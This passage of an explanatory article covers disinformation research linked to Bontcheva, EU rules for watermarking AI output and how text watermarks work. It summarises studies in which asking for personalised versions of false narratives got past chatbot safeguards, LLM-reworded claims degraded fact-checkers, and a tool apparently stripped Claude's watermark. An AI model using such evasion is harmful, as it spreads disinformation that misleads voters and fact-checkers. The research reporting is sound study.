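| Persuasion | 23 techniques | 0.24 (macro) |
| Subjectivity | Subjective and objective sentences | 0.74 to 0.87, depending on language |
| AI-written text | Human and machine writing | 0.85 (macro) |

The persuasion score rises to 0.42 if every decision counts equally, which lets common techniques dominate the result. This indicates that the classifier is poor at recognising rare ones. It still does much better than guessing among the 23 techniques. A highlighted sentence is only a reason to look more closely, since an honest charity appeal would also be highlighted. The assistant highlights the relevant sentences and lets users raise the confidence threshold. Both features fit the lesson DW Innovation, the Deutsche Welle team, drew from vera.ai that developers have to design for trust from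 the start.

Outside research supports the idea that persuasion is a useful clue to disinformation. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) had large language models (LLMs) analyse a text's persuasion strategies before deciding whether it was disinformation. This beat competing methods by 15% on average across five models and five datasets.

The assistant keeps its signals separate, but in a 2025 paper the group used weak supervision to combine signals predicted by an LLM into a verdict. Weak supervision treats each signal as an unreliable vote. It typically estimates how much to trust each vote from how the votes agree with one another, so nobody has to label thousands of articles as true or false.

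Combining signals can be more accurate than relying on one. If three signals each point to the right verdict 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if one LLM predicts all three, a single mistake, such as missing the sarcasm in an article, may make them all wrong together, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

Bontcheva co-wrote a survey of credibility signals with Srba and colleagues, published in 2026. Milner and colleagues cite it as support for saying that most verification tools need technical skill and exist only as separate models, problems the assistant is meant to address. In *From Veracity to Diffusion*, Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero read the survey as a case for richer assessments than a true-or-false label.

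### The EUvsDisinfo dataset

EUvsDisinfo is an EU initiative that records cases of pro-Kremlin disinformation, with links to the misleading articles and to sources that refute them. In 2024 João Leite, Bontcheva and colleagues turned part of its database into a multilingual dataset for training and testing disinformation detectors.

The dataset soon became too old for some tests. Modzelewski and colleagues wanted articles that their LLMs could not have seen in training, but everything in the dataset dated from before 2024, so they collected about 400 newer English articles from the same database. Anyone testing a current model this way would have to collect newer articles again.

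Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, used the dataset as one of four sources for a list of propaganda websites. Human coders judged whether each of 2,183 search results supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. The list flagged only 35% of the pages that supported one, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. The best LLM classified the pages from their content with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the list.

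This result is about blocklists and does not count against detectors trained on the dataset's articles. For the plugin's users, however, it means that a warning about a website is a weak clue and that the absence of a warning is hardly reassuring.

### From deepfakes to language models

In a 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Bontcheva described deepfakes as artificial images and videos that look credible and are hard for citizens to verify. Bontcheva said they could show politicians saying things they had never said, and that pornographic deepfakes could be used in campaigns against journalists. Bontcheva contrasted deepfakes with text and did not mention cloned voices or machine-written articles.

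Both had become central by February 2024, when vera.ai and three other European projects published *Generative AI and Disinformation* (Bontcheva, Papadopoulous and colleagues, 2024), a white paper that Bontcheva edited. Its main argument is that AI has made deception cheap. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a budget of $1.25 million a month in 2016, but by 2024 anyone could make convincing fakes for free or for tens or hundreds of dollars a month.

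AI also undermines journalists' usual way of verifying an image, which is to trace it to its source, as the plugin's search tools do. A generated image has no earlier original to find. Fakes also make real evidence easier to dismiss. For example, pro-Kremlin accounts claimed that a genuine photograph of Bulgaria's prime minister was fabricated.

The paper predicted that AI-made disinformation would play a prominent part in the 2024 elections. Its best example was a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, released just before the 2023 vote, when the media were not allowed to discuss the election. Such cases prove that people tried to influence voters, but not that they succeeded. Two of the paper's contributors later returned to the question in *False Alarm or Real Threat?* (Papadopoulou, Teyssou and colleagues), whose title suggests that it was still open.

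Some of the white paper's other claims are now out of date. It described text-to-video generation as not yet mainstream and reported no known use of it in disinformation. Two years later, Milner and colleagues treated plausible video generated in seconds as an ordinary part of the problem.

The white paper's further claim that no effective safeguards protected society from cheap AI-run disinformation is now too sweeping, at least for chatbots. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots in which Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of request for health disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses, so a determined user could switch to one of them.

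The group's own results are less encouraging. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, tested eight LLMs with 324 false narratives in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. They asked for versions aimed at 150 invented audiences, defined by country, generation and political orientation, and collected 1.6 million texts. Asking for a personalised version made every model more likely to produce content its safeguards should have blocked, by up to 10 percentage points. Models such as Grok and GPT produced such content more than 85% of the time.

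GPT's results here differ sharply from ChatGPT's in the health test, but the two studies used different subjects and requests, and probably different versions of the model. A high rate also does not show that the texts would change anyone's mind. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups* (2026) uses 16 models and ten languages to examine whether personalised texts are harder to detect, a question the 2025 study left aside.

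Forensic detection, which recognises AI-made content from traces in the content itself, was unreliable in 2024. The white paper found no universal detector and listed false alarms as a key problem, because they reduce journalists' trust in detectors and help people dismiss real evidence. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when AI-written articles are rare. If 50 of 1,000 articles are AI-written and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both the AI-written and the human-written ones, it flags 45 AI-written articles and 95 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

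People can also use AI to mislead fact-checking software. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had an LLM reword claims using 15 persuasion techniques and gave them to automated fact-checking systems. The systems became substantially worse at both finding evidence and judging the claims. This is a further argument for having a person decide the verdict, though a person who relies on the software to find evidence would still be working from worse evidence.

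The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, has granted £552,355 for more work on LLM-generated disinformation from December 2025 to November 2028.

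## The EU code on marking AI-generated content, 2025 to 2026

If a company marks content when its AI system generates it, nobody has to determine later whether a machine made it. The EU's AI Act has required this marking since August 2026, with some extra time for older systems. Bontcheva led the group that worked out how companies could comply.

The European Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to write a code of practice. Bontcheva chaired Working Group 1, which dealt with marking and detection by providers, the companies that develop or market AI systems. Dino Pedreschi, of the University of Pisa, and Christian Riess were its vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann, a professor of media studies at Aarhus University, chaired Working Group 2. It covered the visible labels that deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must put on deepfakes and some published text. Bertuzzi (2025)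 reported in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* that technologists would lead the first group and specialists in media and law the second.

Drafting began in November 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. More than 200 stakeholders and representatives of all 27 member states took part, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* (2026). Bontcheva led the drafting of Section 1, on marking, but with so many participants she did not decide its contents alone.

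### Article 50(2) and its four tests

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way so that the content can be detected. Their methods must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable to the extent that current technology allows, given the kind of content and what it costs to mark it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies to every provider in its scope.

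In the final text, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explain how a company can meet each test:

| Test | What it means in the code |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it |
| Reliable | The detector tells the provider's marked content from other content, across different lengths and subjects |
| Robust | The marks survive ordinary handling, such as cropping or compression, and resist deliberate tampering |
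| Interoperable | People can check content whichever company's system made it |

The tests can conflict, because a detector sensitive enough to find a damaged mark will also flag more unmarked content by mistake. Signatories have to pass the tests with all their marks combined, so one mark can make up for another's weakness.

None of the tests concerns truth, so even an accurate press release should carry a mark if it was written with AI, and lies written by people will go unmarked. Marking therefore differs from the work in PHEME, which dealt with whether rumours were true.

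### Metadata, watermarks and a screenshot

Signatories must normally mark audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs in two ways. The first is signed metadata, which is attached to the file and records its AI origin. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the metadata. The second is a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the pixels, sound or words that a matching detector can find.

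Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply or the text on a web page, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The watermark is required only for text of at least 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 150 English words.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a picture of a flooded street and posts a screenshot of the result. They also copy two of the system's replies, one 600 tokens long and the other 40, into posts.

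| Item | Signed metadata | Watermark | What a check can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image file | Present | Present | AI origin, from either mark |
| Screenshot of the image | Lost | Should survive | AI origin, from the watermark only |
| 600-token reply | Not possible | Present | Probable AI origin |
| 40-token reply | Not possible | Not required | Nothing |

A screenshot is a new file and does not inherit the original file's metadata. The code lists screenshots among the ordinary alterations that marks should withstand, so the watermark has to be detectable without the metadata.

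The last row covers much of the material that Bontcheva's team has studied. When PHEME collected its rumours, a tweet was limited to 140 characters, or about 35 tokens. An AI-written post of that length would need no mark today. Bontcheva and the other drafters expect the 200-token limit to fall as methods improve.

Signatories must also offer free detection tools. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run and one user sends very many requests. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free access. Companies may withhold text-watermark detectors from the public, because the results can mislead, but they must give verified experts access. They must delete uploaded material immediately after checking it, which is important to journalists with confidential documents.

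A fact-checker with an image of unknown origin would still have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must therefore introduce an interoperability solution by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common access method that sends each query to the right detector, label the content with a publicly readable "signpost" naming the detector, build a joint detector, or do something comparable. An open standard already exists for metadata.

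### Why a text watermark needs length

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather, and normally uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark instead bases the choice on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit it.

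A simplified calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a passage has 20 places where either of two words would do, and the key determines which one is used. Text written without the key will match it in about half of those places on average, and in all 20 only about once in a million passages. If someone edits the marked passage and 15 matches remain, the evidence is much weaker, because about 2% of unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance. With 200 such places, at least 150 matches would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion unmarked passages. Real detectors score words in more complicated ways, but longer texts also give them stronger evidence.

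The number of free choices also depends on the subject. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no word choice for the watermark to influence. Computer code leaves few free choices for the same reason. A 200-token summary of dates and names may therefore be harder to detect than a 200-token story.

### What changed between the drafts

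*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) was in several respects stricter than later versions. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) relaxed some of the first draft's requirements but added a new one.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
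|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting or logging | Mandatory where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Provenance certificate for text | Mandatory | Encouraged | Absent |
| Publicly readable watermark | Absent | Mandatory for audio, images and video | One of several ways to connect detectors |
| Forensic detection | Mandatory for providers of AI models | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Mandatory | Absent | Absent |
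| Text too short to watermark | Open question | Exempt, no length given | Under 200 tokens |

Fingerprinting means that a provider stores a compact description of each image or recording its system makes, while logging means that it stores the generated text itself. The provider can then look up a suspicious item even if someone has removed the marks. The disadvantage is that the provider keeps a record of what people generated, so the final code gives users control over what the provider stores and for how long.

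The provenance certificate was a signed document that let users prove a text came from a particular AI system. Losing it probably matters little for disinformation, since nobody who wants to pass off AI text as human would show it.

The publicly readable watermark was meant to direct people to the right detector after an image had lost its metadata. According to the March draft, such a mark offered no security guarantees. It remains in the final code as the optional signpost.

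The chairs and vice-chairs said they made measures voluntary in March where the first draft went beyond the obligations in the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires output to be marked and detectable, and a code meant to help companies comply with it cannot easily demand more. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* presented the result as a relaxation, which is fair for most of the entries in the table.

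For forensic detection of unmarked content, the final code adds a technical reason. The drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the four tests. False alarms are a large part of the difficulty, and they matter more the rarer AI-made items are. Suppose a newsroom checks 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are AI-made, with a detector that catches 90% of the AI-made items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

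| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Other items (99,000) | 4,950 | 94,050 |

The detector classifies about 95% of the items correctly, yet only 900 of its 5,850 flags, or 15%, are correct. For even half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the other items. A watermark detector has an advantage because its developer can calculate how often unmarked text would fit the key by chance and set the threshold accordingly. A forensic detector's error rate must be estimated from samples and may change when new AI models or kinds of content appear.

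### Signatories and the first watermarks

According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 that the code adequately covers the obligations in Article 50, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signatories can therefore rely on the code to show compliance anywhere in the EU. Signing is not conclusive proof, and regulators can still investigate, but they may treat signing as a reason to reduce a fine.

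About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, 103 of them Section 1 and 219 Section 2, according to the European Commission (2026). These figures imply that 56 signed both. The totals are a poor measure of how much AI content carries marks, because the Section 1 signatories also include an airline, a provincial council and companies that sell marking tools. More significantly, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed that section.

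The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Newer systems had to comply from August.

Anthropic announced its text watermark that month and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December the watermark also covered older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of them, it may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The text detector is open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, but not to the general public.

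The code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images. Anthropic describes only signed metadata for image files and acknowledges that a screenshot can remove it. Unless an exception applies, a screenshot of an image made with Claude would fail the check in the example above.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a different worry, that press officers who use Claude only to tidy, format or translate their own writing would get it back with an AI signature. The risk is small for light editing, since the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas leave almost nothing to detect. The worry is justified for translation, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic marks translations even though the Commission's final guidelines of July exclude them from the marking obligation, along with source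 code and short outputs, as Reed Smith (2026) explains.

A detected mark should therefore never count as proof that a machine wrote a text. It shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, and Anthropic warns that the mark can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same argument.

### Removal, thresholds and companies outside the code

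A watermark is of little use against people determined to remove it. CREATe, a British centre for copyright research, reported that a developer soon released a tool said to strip the watermark from Claude's text. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but expects some of it to remain after light editing. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examine the wider gap between what policymakers expect of watermarks and what the techniques can do.

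The code requires signatories to test their marks against deliberate attacks and forbids them to offer tools for removing marks, but neither rule binds developers who have not signed it. Marking will probably work best on content whose makers have no reason to hide its origin or do not bother to. That could still be a large share of AI content, but it excludes the organised campaigns that Bontcheva's team has studied.

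Forged marks may be more dangerous than missing ones. Someone who could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph would have a persuasive reason to dismiss it, much as pro-Kremlin accounts dismissed the real picture of Bulgaria's prime minister. Signatories must test whether their systems detect such tampering.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another gap. The December draft would have required their developers to build a mark into the model itself. According to its glossary, such a mark has limited security because the key has to be supplied with the model. The final code only encourages model providers to build watermarks into their models. A company that builds a product on an unmarked open model still has to mark the output, but a propagandist running the model privately is unlikely to do so.

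The code calls for "low error rates" but sets no numerical thresholds, a weakness that the drafters could have reduced. Each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The earlier drafts at least named false positives and false negatives as measures, while the final version calls for relevant metrics "such as the error rate". A company could report 95% accuracy for the detector in the newsroom example without mentioning that most of its flags were wrong.

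Not setting a single figure is defensible, because one would be too strict for short texts or too lenient for long videos, and would soon be out of date. The drafters also require companies to test on varied content and to let regulators review the results. But companies could still publish both error rates separately, and unless they do, outsiders can't compare their detectors. Bontcheva's work on RumourEval had shown that using a different measure changed the winner.

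On 18 November the Section 1 list was missing several important companies, including xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The law still applies to them, and some may mark their output by other means, but they have to demonstrate compliance case by case and can expect more questions from regulators. The practical problem for fact-checkers is that the code's promises of free detectors and interoperability do not bind these companies. xAI's Grok readily wrote personalised disinformation in the Sheffield group's tests.

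Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the marking itself. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed and no extra tokens. Google DeepMind tested watermarked answers on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Running detectors and documenting tests costs more, which burdens small companies most, but the code lets them use marks, detectors and test results from the company whose model they build on. About half of the organisations that had signed by July were small and recent companies, although many may have signed only the section on labels, which doesn't require running a detector.

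### Bontcheva's statements on marking

Bontcheva does not appear to have given an interview or published an article about marking AI content. The 2019 interview on deepfakes predates the AI Act. The nearest thing to a statement is the introduction to each of the two drafts, which Bontcheva signed with the five other chairs and vice-chairs.

In December they wrote that they had had too little time to work out detailed proposals on every issue, and asked for advice on marking software code and very short texts. In March they again described their task as balancing conflicting views, and acknowledged that consensus might not be possible on everything. They did not say in either introduction who favoured which measure.

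Pedreschi told the University of Pisa that the code could help the fight against disinformation by making it easier to recognise whether content is of human or artificial origin. He was speaking for himself, though Bontcheva may well agree. The code's caution about forensic detection matches the 2024 white paper that Bontcheva edited, but this does not show whether Bontcheva would have preferred to keep December's stricter rules.
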